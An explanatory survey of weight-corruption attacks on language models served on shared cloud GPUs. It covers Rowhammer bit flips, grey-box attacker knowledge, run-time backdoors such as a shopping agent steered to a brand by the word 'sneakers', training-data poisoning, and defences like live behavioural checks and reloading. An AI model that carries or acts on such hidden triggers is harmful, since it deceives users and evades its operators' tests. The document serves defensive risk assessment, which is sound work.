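# Grey-box corruption of model weights during inference on cloud and shared LLM infrastructure

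## Weights in memory and who shares the machine

A trained large language model computes its answers using a long list of numbers called weights. While the model is serving users, its weights are held in a computer's memory, usually that of a graphics processor (GPU). Weight corruption is any unauthorised change to those stored numbers. In a bit-flip attack, which is one type of weight corruption, the attacker changes chosen bits, the ones and zeros that make up the numbers, so that the model behaves differently. Most research on these attacks has assumed that the attacker has an exact copy of the model. Some newer work drops that assumption, which makes the subject relevant to organisations that keep their weights private but run them on somebody else's hardware.

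Suppose a hospital takes an open model, whose weights anybody can download, trains it further on its own patient records, and keeps the new weights private. It has no suitable GPUs, so it rents one from a cloud company, and another customer's programs run on the same card. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same example, in which a hospital guards its weights and data but the architecture (the number, kind and size of the model's layers) is public. A grey-box attacker knows the architecture but has neither the weights nor the data.

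Somebody who has to judge whether the hospital is exposed needs answers to six questions, roughly in this order:

1. What does the attacker have to know about the model?
2. Can they work out which weights are worth changing without the hospital's copy?
3. Can they reach the memory that holds those weights, and change it?
4. If they do, what happens to the service and the people who rely on it?
5. How exposed is this particular deployment compared with others?
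6. Which protections work, and how can the hospital check that they are switched on?

A firm "no" to the second or third question rules out an attack aimed at particular weights, though not necessarily other attacks. Much of the published work establishes little more than a "yes" to the second question, which proves little on its own.

### The parties

Serving a private model on shared infrastructure involves five roles. The model owner has the private weights. The serving operator runs the software that loads the model and answers requests. The cloud provider owns the machines and decides who shares them and how. A co-tenant is another customer whose code runs on the same physical machine or GPU. An API user sends text to the service and gets text back.

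One organisation can fill several roles. The hospital is both owner and operator, and its doctors are the API users. With machine learning as a service (MLaaS), where a provider hosts models or the hardware to run them, the operator may be a separate company or the cloud provider. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) describes only two parties, users and a service provider, but notes that customers who do not trust one another may share the underlying hardware.

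The difference between a co-tenant and an API user is easy to lose in this literature, and it matters a good deal. An API user supplies words, and the operator's software decides what the GPU does with them. A co-tenant supplies programs. The attacker whom Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, assume has no administrator's rights but can launch their own code on the card. A chat window does not offer that. (Nothing stops one person from holding both kinds of account, changing the weights from one and watching the effect from the other.)

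The hospital would suffer the harm, but the cloud provider controls most of the settings that determine whether the harm is possible.

### From the file to the GPU

The weights start out as a file. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs used in nearly all of this research, describes loading it in two steps. The software reads the weights from storage into host memory (the server's ordinary memory, next to its CPU), then transfers them to GPU memory. When the file is in cloud storage, the software often downloads it to a local disk first. Microsoft (2026) says the default loader on its Azure cloud does this, and recommends a faster one that skips the disk and streams the file through host memory.

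At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, according to *JointServe* (2026), a paper on serving several models from limited GPU memory. A hospital renting one GPU would more likely run a small model. In NVIDIA's tests, one such model, Llama 3 8B, was a 15-gigabyte file that took about 5 to 86 seconds to load, depending on the storage, the loader and its settings.

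Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* that the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model fill about 65% of the memory on a 40-gigabyte card and stay the same throughout serving. Close to 30% goes to the KV cache, where the serving system keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word. The cache grows and shrinks with every request, so an error there usually disappears when the system discards the request's data, whereas an error in a weight stays and affects the answers of everyone who uses the model.

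How long a model stays in GPU memory depends on how the operator runs the service. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a working cluster that keeps popular models loaded, each with its own long-lived GPU reservation. The cluster loads rarely used models at the first request and unloads them when idle. On "serverless" platforms, customers pay by use and models take turns on the hardware. The serverless platforms that *Tangram* (2025) sets out to improve discard everything in GPU memory, including the weights, when a model's turn ends.

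An assessor of any such policy needs to know where the next copy of the weights comes from. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, this depends on the level of "sleep mode". At level 2, the program discards the weights and reads them from disk again on waking (vLLM, 2025), which would remove any bit flips that had occurred in memory. At level 1, it moves the weights to host memory and later moves them back, which would presumably preserve any flipped bits. Level 1 is the default and the faster of the two, and vLLM recommends it for frequent switching.

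Host memory can also hold a standing backup of the weights. In a *ModelLess* (2026) experiment, two tenants shared eight GPUs, and the weight backups and saved request data together took up about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes of memory. A clean backup can restore the weights after an error on the GPU. But the backup can also be corrupted, and every restore would then bring the error back.

Some loaders can compare the weight file with a checksum, a short number computed from its contents. This check finishes before the first request arrives, so it cannot detect later changes.

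### What one bit can do

Whether a flipped bit matters depends mostly on which bit it is. A common format for weights is FP16, which spends 16 bits on each number: one for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. With *s*, *e* and *m* for the three parts read as whole numbers, the value of an ordinary FP16 number is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

For 0.5, the exponent part is 14, or 01110 in binary, since 2^(14 − 15) is one half. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 01110 into 11110, which is 30, so the value becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction instead turns 0.5 into about 0.5005, which is too small a change to notice.

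Flipping the same top exponent bit multiplies any normal FP16 number between −1 and 1 by 65,536, and most of a language model's weights fall in that range. A number from 1 up to 2 becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number").

Operators often shrink a model by quantisation, which means storing its weights in fewer bits. In the INT8 format, each weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, and the software multiplies it by a scale factor to get the value it needs. A stored 5 is 00000101 in binary. Flipping the first bit, which carries the sign, makes it 10000101, which is −123. If the scale factor is 0.01, the weight goes from 0.05 to −1.23. This error is serious but limited, because flipping the sign bit always changes the stored number by exactly 128, so a weight cannot jump to tens of thousands unless the scale factor is enormous.

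To compute each output of a layer, the GPU multiplies the layer's inputs by weights and adds up the products, often thousands of them. If one weight becomes 65,536 times too large, its product can swamp the rest of the sum, and the error spreads to the next layer, which takes the wrong total as input. The same thing happens for every piece of text the model processes.

Still, most single bit flips have no visible effect. A model with eight billion weights in FP16 has 128 billion bits, and Almalky and colleagues report that corrupting bits at random does not disrupt a language model's performance. Wang and colleagues also note that trained networks tolerate some untargeted changes. So an attacker has to target specific bits, which is why the second of the six questions has attracted so much research.

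### Rowhammer, error correction and the IOMMU

An attacker also needs a way to flip a bit in someone else's memory. The usual candidate is Rowhammer, a fault in DRAM memory chips, which store each bit as a small electric charge in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the hardware refreshes every row at short intervals (within 32 milliseconds in GDDR6 memory). Reading data activates the whole row that contains it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that activating one row many times quickly makes charge leak from the rows beside it. If enough charge leaks before the next refresh, a bit in those neighboring rows flips.

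In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker reads their own memory so rapidly that bits can flip in physically neighbouring rows, including rows that hold the victim's data. The attacker needs no permission to write to the victim's memory, because ordinary access rules only control which addresses a program may use. Some cells flip much more easily than others, so the attacker cannot choose any bit they want. Chip makers have added countermeasures, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed them. Rowhammer has been known in ordinary server memory for more than a decade, and since 2025 researchers have also demonstrated it on GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which is common on workstation cards such as NVIDIA's RTX A6000. Data-centre accelerators such as the A100 and H100 mostly use HBM instead.

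Error-correcting code, or ECC, is the standard remedy for stray bit errors. The memory stores extra bits with each group of data bits so that the hardware can detect errors when it reads the group back. The workstation cards that Lin and colleagues studied in *GPUThor* appear to use one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data. If one bit in the group has flipped, the hardware repairs it and the program carries on. If two have flipped, the hardware detects the error but cannot repair it, and on these cards it stops every running program and leaves the GPU unusable until a reset. If three or more have flipped, the hardware may "correct" the data to another wrong value and report nothing. This is called silent data corruption, and for a hospital it is worse than a crash, which somebody would notice.

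*GPUBreach* (Lin et al.) reports that ECC slows GDDR cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory. It also identifies two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The provider used for the smaller cards in *GPUThor* gave customers no option to turn ECC on. A rented card may therefore be running without ECC even if its data sheet lists the feature.

The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. A GPU can read and write host memory directly, without going through the CPU. If nothing limited that access, a misbehaving card could reach anything on the server. The IOMMU gives some protection to a copy of the weights in host memory but none to the copy on the card, because the GPU's traffic with its own memory does not pass through it. The *GPUBreach* attack showed that even the protection of host memory has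 gaps.

### Ways of sharing a GPU

An administrator normally has to turn on GPU sharing. Kubernetes, the software that many clusters use to assign work to machines, allocates GPUs in whole numbers. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* explains that a container (a program packaged with its own software environment) therefore gets an entire card even if it needs only a fraction of it. To reduce this waste, cloud companies offer ways to divide a card.

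The simplest way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the processor many times a second. The hospital's weights stay in memory while the other customer's program runs. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says there is no memory or fault isolation between the sharers, and Red Hat's *About GPU time slicing* says the workloads share the same GPU memory "without strict isolation". Google Cloud, however, lists address-space isolation among the features of its own time-sharing. Both accounts can be true because programs with separate address spaces can still share physical memory. The other customer's program has its own set of addresses, so it cannot read the hospital's weights directly. But both customers' data is in the same chips with no fixed boundary between them, which makes Rowhammer a concern.

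Time-slicing is also what a small service is likely to end up with. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* notes that it works on every NVIDIA machine type Amazon rents out, and recommends it for inference services that idle between requests, as a hospital's assistant would overnight. If the hospital has the whole cluster to itself, only its own programs share the GPU. Strangers may share it if the company running the cluster sells access to several customers. Someone who can see the cluster's settings can often tell whether a GPU is time-sliced, because NVIDIA's software adds "-SHARED" to the product name by default. A customer with only a login or an API would have to ask.

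NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on the GPU at the same time. They too have separate addresses, but NVIDIA's *Concepts* lists memory bandwidth, caches and capacity as shared between them. NVIDIA designed MPS for programs that cooperate, and its *When to Use MPS* explains that one program's fatal error reaches all the others on that GPU. The mode that admits several users at once also removes the isolation between them. MPS therefore seems a poor choice for customers who do not know each other.

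Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, divides the hardware into as many as seven partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the feature, each partition has its own path to memory, including its own memory controllers and address lines. NVIDIA recommends MIG there to cloud providers with many tenants. A 40-gigabyte A100 splits into eight memory slices of 5 gigabytes each. The 15-gigabyte Llama model would need a 20-gigabyte partition, and the card has room for two of those. An assessor can draw only limited conclusions from the word "MIG" in a contract, because many cards don't have it and a provider can combine it with other sharing methods. The RTX A6000, for example, is absent from NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs*. Google Cloud recommends time-sharing or MPS inside a MIG partition, which would put another tenant back in the same slice of memory.

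Cloud companies that rent out virtual machines can also share a GPU among them as virtual GPUs. A technical brief from NVIDIA classes this as time-sharing by software, with separate address spaces and IOMMU protection for each virtual machine. For the weights on the card, this resembles time-slicing more than MIG, unless the provider builds the virtual GPUs on MIG partitions.

Finally, the hospital can rent the whole GPU. No other customer's code then runs on it, so customers do not have neighbouring rows in its memory. Other customers may still share the server and the host memory that the weights pass through on their way to the GPU.

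### Where the research came from

Papers on bit-flip attacks, such as *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence, cite two works from 2019 as early landmarks. *Bit-Flip Attack* introduced a step-by-step search for the most harmful bits in a neural network, and *Terminal Brain Damage* examined how badly networks fail under hardware faults. Both dealt with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. *DeepHammer* followed in 2020 and is cited in *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating and repairing such damage. Language models became targets in 2024 with *AttentionBreaker*, a method for finding their weak bits, and *PrisonBreak*, which used fewer than 25 bit flips to remove a model's safety training. *SilentStriker* (2025), another attack on language models, cites both, along with *Tossing in the Dark* (2024), a grey-box attack on neural networks. Almalky and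 colleagues brought the grey-box approach to language models in 2025. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*, published in March 2026, was the first study of targeted attacks on models that carry out tasks in several steps.

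## How corruption during inference differs from poisoning during training

An attacker can make the hospital's model misbehave without touching its memory. They can plant harmful documents in its training data, which researchers call poisoning, or alter the model file before the hospital loads it. Checking training data and downloads gives the hospital some protection against both attacks, but most of these checks do not protect weights in memory.

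All three attacks can produce a backdoor, also called a "trojan" in many papers. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model do what the attacker wants when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The attacks have little else in common.

| | Poisoned training data | Tampered model file | Weights changed in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
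| **Access needed** | A way to get documents into the training data, such as publishing them on the web | Permission to alter the stored file, or a doctored copy that the victim downloads | Code running on the same machine or GPU; in most published attacks, also an exact copy of the weights |
| **When it acts** | Enters during training, acts after release | Enters between training and loading, acts once loaded | Enters and acts while the model is serving |
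| **Evidence left** | The documents, and a backdoor in every copy of the weights | A file that differs from the original | Altered bits in one running copy, and odd answers in any logs |
| **How long it lasts** | Through every copy and reload, though clean training can weaken it | Until someone replaces the file | Until the operator reloads the weights from a clean copy |
| **Who is affected** | Users of the model, and perhaps of models built on it | Users of every service that loads the file | Users of that one running copy |
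| **What removes it** | Retraining without the documents, or further training that erases the backdoor | Restoring a trusted file and reloading | Reloading from a trusted file |

### Poisoned data and tampered files

Earlier work on poisoning assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with some ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words), so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor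 worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

This attacker needs no access to the victim's systems. They publish some pages and hope that a developer collects them. If the model learns the backdoor, every copy of the weights contains it. Souly and colleagues also tested how long a backdoor survives, using one that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text weakened it slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. So the hospital should not count on fine-tuning with its own clean records to remove a backdoor from a public model. Fine-tuning could even make matters worse, since *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular speaker, cites work in which fine-tuning is itself the trigger.

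Tampering with a finished file is more direct, since the attacker edits the weights without having to influence training. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) describes backdoors made from very small changes to a trained network's weights. Rounding can also change weights slightly when they move between hardware or software frameworks, and a backdoor of this kind can be mistaken for these rounding differences. A checksum exposes any change to the file, however small, provided that somebody computed it before the tampering.

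### When every record is clean

Suppose a doctor reports that the hospital's AI assistant has started to give dangerous advice about one drug. The hospital finds nothing wrong in its training records or the log of the training run. The model file matches its checksum, and when an engineer loads it on a test machine and asks about the drug, the answers are fine. If the cause is a few flipped bits in the serving GPU's memory, these results are all accurate, but they miss the fault because the hospital never checked the copy of the weights in that memory.

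Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, planted a backdoor in a small image classifier by running Rowhammer on real memory chips. They point out that the attack leaves the stored model unchanged, so once the program leaves memory, only its wrong outputs remain as evidence. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, another Rowhammer attack on image classifiers, add that any reload from disk, whether for maintenance or for the audit itself, restores the clean weights and destroys the evidence in memory.

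Corrupting weights during inference leaves traces while the model is running, because the wrong bits are in memory and anyone who can read that memory can compare them with the file. *CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness of weight corruption, since the traces appear both in the model's performance and in the weights themselves, where an integrity check can find them. Reloading the model removes the wrong bits. Some papers describe these attacks as leaving no forensic traces at all, which seems too strong because it is true only after a reload.

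Operators usually respond to a misbehaving service by restarting it. Here, that protects patients but erases the weights in memory, which may be needed to find out what happened. An operator can protect patients and still investigate by taking the copy out of service without unloading it, then saving its weights before restarting. The reload also helps locate the fault. If the bad advice stops, the fault was probably in memory, though a reload cannot show whether an attacker or a stray hardware error caused it. If the bad advice continues, the most likely source is the file or the training data.

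A restart doesn't always read the weight file from disk, because operating systems keep copies of recently used files in spare host memory and reuse them. Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *Tossing in the Dark*, note that when the flipped bits are in the cached copy, the operating system keeps supplying that copy until something else replaces it. Even when reloading does remove the damage, a co-tenant who is still on the machine could try again. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, confirmed that the weak memory cells they had found were still weak after a reboot.

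Large services often run several copies of a model and spread requests among them. If one copy were corrupted, the service would give bad answers only some of the time, and two doctors asking the same question could get different advice. This would make the problems users report harder to reproduce, but the operator could compare the corrupted copy with the others, which are probably clean.

### What the attacker gives up

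A poisoner can use the whole training run, which repeatedly adjusts weights throughout the model until the unwanted behaviour fits in with everything else the model has learned. Souly and colleagues found in their experiments that one backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, while leaving its other refusals in place. A memory attacker has to get a comparable result by changing between one and a few dozen bits in a finished model.

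Attackers also cannot choose those bits freely. Tol and colleagues found that about 0.036% of the cells in 128 megabytes of ordinary DDR3 memory could flip. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. The researchers estimate that an attacker who needs one particular bit in a page to flip is almost sure to find a suitable page somewhere in those 128 megabytes. The chance drops to about 3% for two particular bits in the same page, and to 0.003% for three. The share of pages with at least one cell that could flip also varies widely between memory modules. It was 7%, 37% and 61% in the three DDR4 modules that Roy and colleagues tested.

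The memory attacker also has to run code on the victim's machine, at least long enough to flip the bits. Roy and colleagues treat this as a one-time requirement, because the change persists for as long as the model stays loaded. On a service that reloads its weights every night, the attacker would have to run the code again every day.

Attackers who corrupt a model's weights during inference can choose their victim and when to attack. Someone who shares a GPU with a hospital's model, for example, can wait until the model has passed its tests and is in service. A poisoner cannot know which developers will use the poisoned documents or what the finished model will be like.

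### Backdoors planted at run time

Corruption in memory can affect every request or only some. In the attacks that Almalky and colleagues describe, the flipped bits affect all prompts, either degrading the model broadly or pushing every input towards one chosen answer. *TFL* (2026), a paper on targeted attacks, cites an earlier paper in which a single flipped bit severely damaged several language models. Damage on that scale tends to get noticed. A backdoor planted at run time takes effect only when its trigger is present, so the attacker has to find bits that, when flipped, change the model's output with the trigger but hardly change it otherwise.

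The best-known example is OneFlip, which Li and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025. It plants a backdoor in an image classifier by flipping one bit. Most earlier attacks started from a trigger, such as a pattern in the corner of a picture, and then searched for bits that would make the model respond to it. OneFlip chooses the bit first, picking one whose flip moderately changes a single weight, and then designs a faint pattern that makes the model rely heavily on that weight.

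In the researchers' illustration, the flip raises a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On a normal picture, the input to that weight is about 0.1, so its contribution to the total rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which changes almost nothing. The trigger pattern raises the input to 10, so the contribution becomes 15, enough to decide the answer.

The trigger and the bit flip have little effect separately. On a standard dataset of small images in ten categories, the trigger alone produced the attacker's answer 14% of the time, and the flip alone produced it 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Together they produced it 99.96% of the time. Across four image datasets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on average and lowered the model's accuracy by 0.06 percentage points. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduces a second one-bit attack, SoleFlip.

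Those figures cover only the intended flip. On real chips, hammering a row may also flip other weak cells near the target. Roy and colleagues repeated OneFlip on their three memory modules with a classifier that normally gets about 90% of pictures right. The attack worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the other two, its success rate fell to 83% and 67%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 78% and 64%. Roy and colleagues designed a rival attack, so their comparison calls for some caution, but the extra flips are a plausible explanation for the drop. Their own method accounts for all the flips that a given module will produce. It reached about 90% success on all three modules, with accuracy of about 85% on the same classifier. An owner who tested the running copy could detect even that five-point loss.

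Both attacks require the exact weights, as do two run-time backdoors for more complicated systems, a shopping assistant and a robot. In *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents*, the trigger can be an ordinary word. After the bit flips, the shopping assistant recommends the attacker's chosen brand when a request contains "sneakers", and it handles other requests much as before. This worked 92.6% to 99.2% of the time on six language models. Customers type the trigger themselves, so the attacker never has to send a request. In the hospital, the trigger could presumably be a drug's name.

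In *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), flipping 68 bits made a robot-control model fail at its task when a trigger object, such as a red mug, was in view. The attack succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, and performance without the object fell by at most 1.5 points. It is hard to see how an attacker would make those flips with Rowhammer, though. Sixty of them fall within about 17 kilobytes of weights, so if those weights sit together in memory, the attacker would need a dozen or more chosen flips in each of four or five pages. Tol and colleagues estimate that an attacker has almost no chance of getting even three in one page.

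### Which poisoning defences carry over

Filtering the training data doesn't prevent an attack on weights in memory, because the attack doesn't rely on poisoned data. Testing the model before release and scanning the stored file don't detect the attack either, because both check a clean copy of the model.

Behavioural tests used to find poisoning can also detect corruption during inference if the operator runs them on the live copy. The simplest test is to send a fixed set of questions through the normal service at intervals and compare the answers with those the model gave just after loading. This should reveal corruption that affects every request, and it would also pick up the side effects that Roy and colleagues measured on real chips. A clean backdoor could still go undetected, as it does when poisoned models pass ordinary evaluations, because none of the questions contains the trigger.

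Some methods look for the trigger directly. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for image classifiers, finds the smallest change that would move any picture into each category. If one category needs an unusually small change, it may be the target of a backdoor. Roy and colleagues note that this and similar methods examine a loaded model, so they fail if the auditor loads a fresh copy. The methods might work on the running copy, but Roy and colleagues leave live monitoring to future work. Neural Cleanse also needs a short list of possible answers, which a language model writing free text does not have. Li and colleagues add that operators run such checks only periodically, because they use processor time and memory bandwidth, and an attacker can flip a bit between checks.

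Further training is a common remedy for poisoning. A model corrupted in memory doesn't need it, because reloading the weights is faster and repairs the model completely. But further training before an attack can help by making the attacker's copy of the weights out of date. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers for five more rounds, then attacked them with bits and triggers worked out on the old weights, and also tried other bits in the same weights. Average success fell to 13% on the ten-category image dataset and about 2% on the largest dataset. The best combinations still worked about 99% of the time, so the researchers conclude that the threat remains. However, they could test every combination, whereas an attacker without the new weights would have to find a good one by trial and error, flipping real bits on somebody else's machine. The low average is therefore probably more relevant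 to an owner who fine-tunes privately.

Input filtering can, in principle, also work against corruption during inference, because an ordinary run-time backdoor needs its trigger to arrive in a request. Li and colleagues concede that filtering could hinder their attack, but reply that an attacker could use a less visible trigger. Filtering is harder with language models, because the trigger can be an ordinary word such as "sneakers", which a filter can hardly reject as it would a strange string of characters. The attack in *CacheTrap* needs no trigger in the input. The attacker flips a bit in the KV cache while the model is handling a request, and this flip acts as the trigger and leaves the weights unchanged.

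### Where the boundary blurs

The contrast between a lasting backdoor and a temporary one holds only if the attacker acts after training has finished. Training also keeps weights in memory, often on rented machines, and the weights in memory at the end go into the saved file. Li and colleagues mention that a bit flipped in the last stage of training would become permanent.

Cai, Zhang and Yao, in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, modelled a subtler attack, in which the attacker repeatedly disturbs a network's intermediate results while it trains on examples of one category. The network comes to associate the disturbance with that category, and the attacker later works out an input pattern that has the same effect. The attacker never alters the data or the training program. The attack's success rate averaged 99.98% on image classifiers.

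*DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, describes a later attack that used real Rowhammer flips in ordinary server memory. The victim downloads a clean public model and fine-tunes it on clean data, much as the hospital did. The attacker knows the public model and the task but not the weights as they change, so they use their own models to look for flips that should also work on the victim's. Between 11 and 49 flips during fine-tuning left a backdoor that worked 97.8% of the time on average and survived further fine-tuning. The experiments used image models that the victim trained mainly on CPUs, so they don't show that the attack works for a language model on a GPU.

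If it did, the hospital's data would pass inspection, and its file would match its checksum because the hospital would have computed the checksum after the damage. Every reload would restore the backdoor. Tests before release would become useful again, since the saved model would already contain the fault. An assessor would therefore need to ask where the fine-tuning took place as well as where the model is served.

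Attackers can also prepare a model before release and cause a hardware fault afterwards. In *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need*, the attacker takes part in training and releases a "high-risk" model, built so that an attack needs very few bit flips once someone deploys it. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes a backdoor for networks on small embedded devices, which an attacker plants through poisoned data or edited weights. The backdoor stays dormant until a physical fault during inference activates it, so a tester who only varies the inputs would not supply the trigger.

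## What a grey-box attacker knows

OneFlip and most other run-time backdoors start from an exact copy of the victim's weights, which the hospital has kept private. How much this protects the hospital depends on what the attacker has instead. Researchers use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows part of the system, but they don't agree on which part. One such attacker has an exact copy of a large piece of the model and can query it, while another knows only the architecture. When a paper reports that a grey-box attack works, an assessor therefore still has to check what the researchers assumed the attacker knew and could do.

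### Seven things an attacker might know

- The architecture: the number, kind and size of the layers.
- The base model: the public model, if any, from which the owner started.
- The exact weights now in memory.
- The number format in which the operator stores them, such as FP16 or INT8.
- Task data: examples like those the model handles, which for the hospital would be patient notes.
- Query access: the ability to send inputs and see what comes back.
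- The memory layout: where each weight physically sits.

An attacker can have one of these without the others. The table compares three grey-box threat models with the white-box attacks on language models that Almalky and colleagues list as earlier work. All of these attackers also need a way to cause faults in the victim's memory.

| | White-box attacks | Wang and colleagues (Groan) | Almalky and colleagues (Invisible Hands) | Al Nahian and colleagues (CacheTrap) |
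|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Architecture** | Known | Known for the public part | Known | Known |
| **Base model** | Not needed | Known; the victim uses part of it unchanged | Any public model with the same architecture | The public model that the victim fine-tuned |
| **Exact weights** | All | Public part only | None | None |
| **Number format** | Known from the copy | 8-bit integers | Taken for granted; tests at 8 and 4 bits | Taken for granted; hardware test in FP16 |
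| **Task data** | Samples, or knowledge of the task | The task and a small sample of similar data | None for general damage; test questions for a chosen answer | None |
| **Query access** | Not needed to find the bits | Needed; answers only | Not needed to find the bits | Not needed to find the bits |
| **Memory layout** | Taken for granted | Partly known, through a shared file | Presumed discoverable | Presumed discoverable |

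Even within one paper, "grey-box" can cover different amounts of attacker knowledge. When the goal is to make a model pick a particular answer rather than just break it, Almalky and colleagues also give the attacker the test questions, but still call the attack grey-box.

### Groan: an exact copy of part of the model

At the USENIX Security conference in August 2024, Wang and colleagues presented Groan, which they describe as the first grey-box attack to plant a backdoor at run time. They treat a model as an encoder, which turns the input into a list of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an answer. Training a large encoder is expensive, so many developers download a public one, leave its weights unchanged and train only a small decoder for their own task.

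The Groan attacker has the encoder's exact weights but knows nothing about the decoder, including its size and training data. They know the model's task and can send it images, getting back a label without a confidence score. They also have some unlabelled images of the kind the model classifies: 2,000 for a dataset with ten categories and 10,000 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

The attacker runs an ordinary program on the victim's machine, and that program can open the same encoder file that the victim's program uses. The operating system keeps one copy of the file in memory for both programs. Access to the same file is probably the hardest condition to meet. If the hospital kept its own copy of a public encoder in private storage, another customer could know every weight in it but couldn't open the hospital's file.

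The attacker can flip bits only in the encoder, so they have to predict how the flips will affect the output of a decoder they have never seen. In Groan, the attacker builds a stand-in by sending pictures to the victim model, collecting the labels, and using them to train their own decoder on top of the public encoder. They then find the pictures that are hardest for the stand-in to classify, get the victim's labels for those, and train it again. They do a further round with pictures that carry a draft of the trigger. Once the stand-in is good enough, the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and choosing another bit to flip, rejecting any bit that cannot be flipped in the memory chips or that would reduce accuracy too much.

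Wang and colleagues tested this on six image classifiers stored as 8-bit integers, using real Rowhammer flips in ordinary DDR4 memory. Groan needed 48 flips on average. The trigger then produced the attacker's label 89.9% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 3.1 percentage points. The trigger was a square patch covering about a tenth of the image, so a person looking at it would have seen the patch.

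The average of 48 covers a wide range, from 11 flips for the easiest model to 136 for the largest, a vision model with 632 million weights. The number of flips grew more slowly than model size. The largest model had over seven times as many weights as the next largest of its type but needed only 1.6 times as many flips. Size may therefore protect large models less than their weight counts suggest, but even a small language model, with 8 billion weights, is far larger than any model tested.

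When the researchers kept the number of queries at 3,000 but chose the pictures at random, the attack's success rates across three classifiers were 92% to 96% on the attacker's surrogate model but only 54% to 67% on the victims. The victims' accuracy on ordinary pictures also dropped to between 61% and 77%, which an owner would notice. The attacker could not have predicted either result from the surrogate alone. For an assessor, success on a surrogate is therefore weak evidence of success on the victim unless someone has tested the attack on both.

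Wang and colleagues left language models to later work, but they argue that the same arrangement exists for them. Their example is NYUTron, a language model trained on medical text to help physicians make decisions under time pressure. Hospitals could share the main model and keep their own task-specific parts private. The stand-in method would need to be adapted for a chatbot, because it relies on a victim model that outputs labels from a fixed list, and a chatbot generates free text.

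A private model can consist mostly of public weights. Suppose a hospital freezes a public model's weights and trains only a small add-on with its patient records. The resulting model is private in the sense that nobody else can reproduce its answers. But anyone can download almost all of the weights it keeps in GPU memory, and for those weights the attacker is effectively white-box.

### Do deployers publish their architecture?

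The attacker in *Invisible Hands* knows much less, having only the model's architecture and not even its gradients (which measure how strongly each weight affects the result). Almalky and colleagues defend the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture by arguing that organisations commonly describe their models' design in model cards and similar documents. Al Nahian and colleagues make the same argument for CacheTrap, with the same two citations. One is a paper about scoring the readability of Wikipedia, and the other is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models whose weights the company does not release.

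That card does not support the argument. Its section on the models' training and characteristics covers training data, the extended thinking mode, crowd workers, carbon footprint and the usage policy. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) checked specifically for architecture in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. It found that Anthropic had not disclosed the components, size or architecture of Claude 4, and recorded the company's explanation that its parameter count and architecture are proprietary. Little had changed by October 2026, when the "Model architecture and training methodology" field on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) contained a sentence or two about the stages of training for each current model.

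Other companies are similar. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself. A developer with no points may still have disclosed some basic properties, because earning the point for them requires disclosing them all. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, but doesn't give the number of layers or experts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), which covers the next version, refers readers back to that card. Knowing the general type of network would not let an attacker build a surrogate.

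This secrecy is not new. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture, including its size, out of the model's technical report that year.

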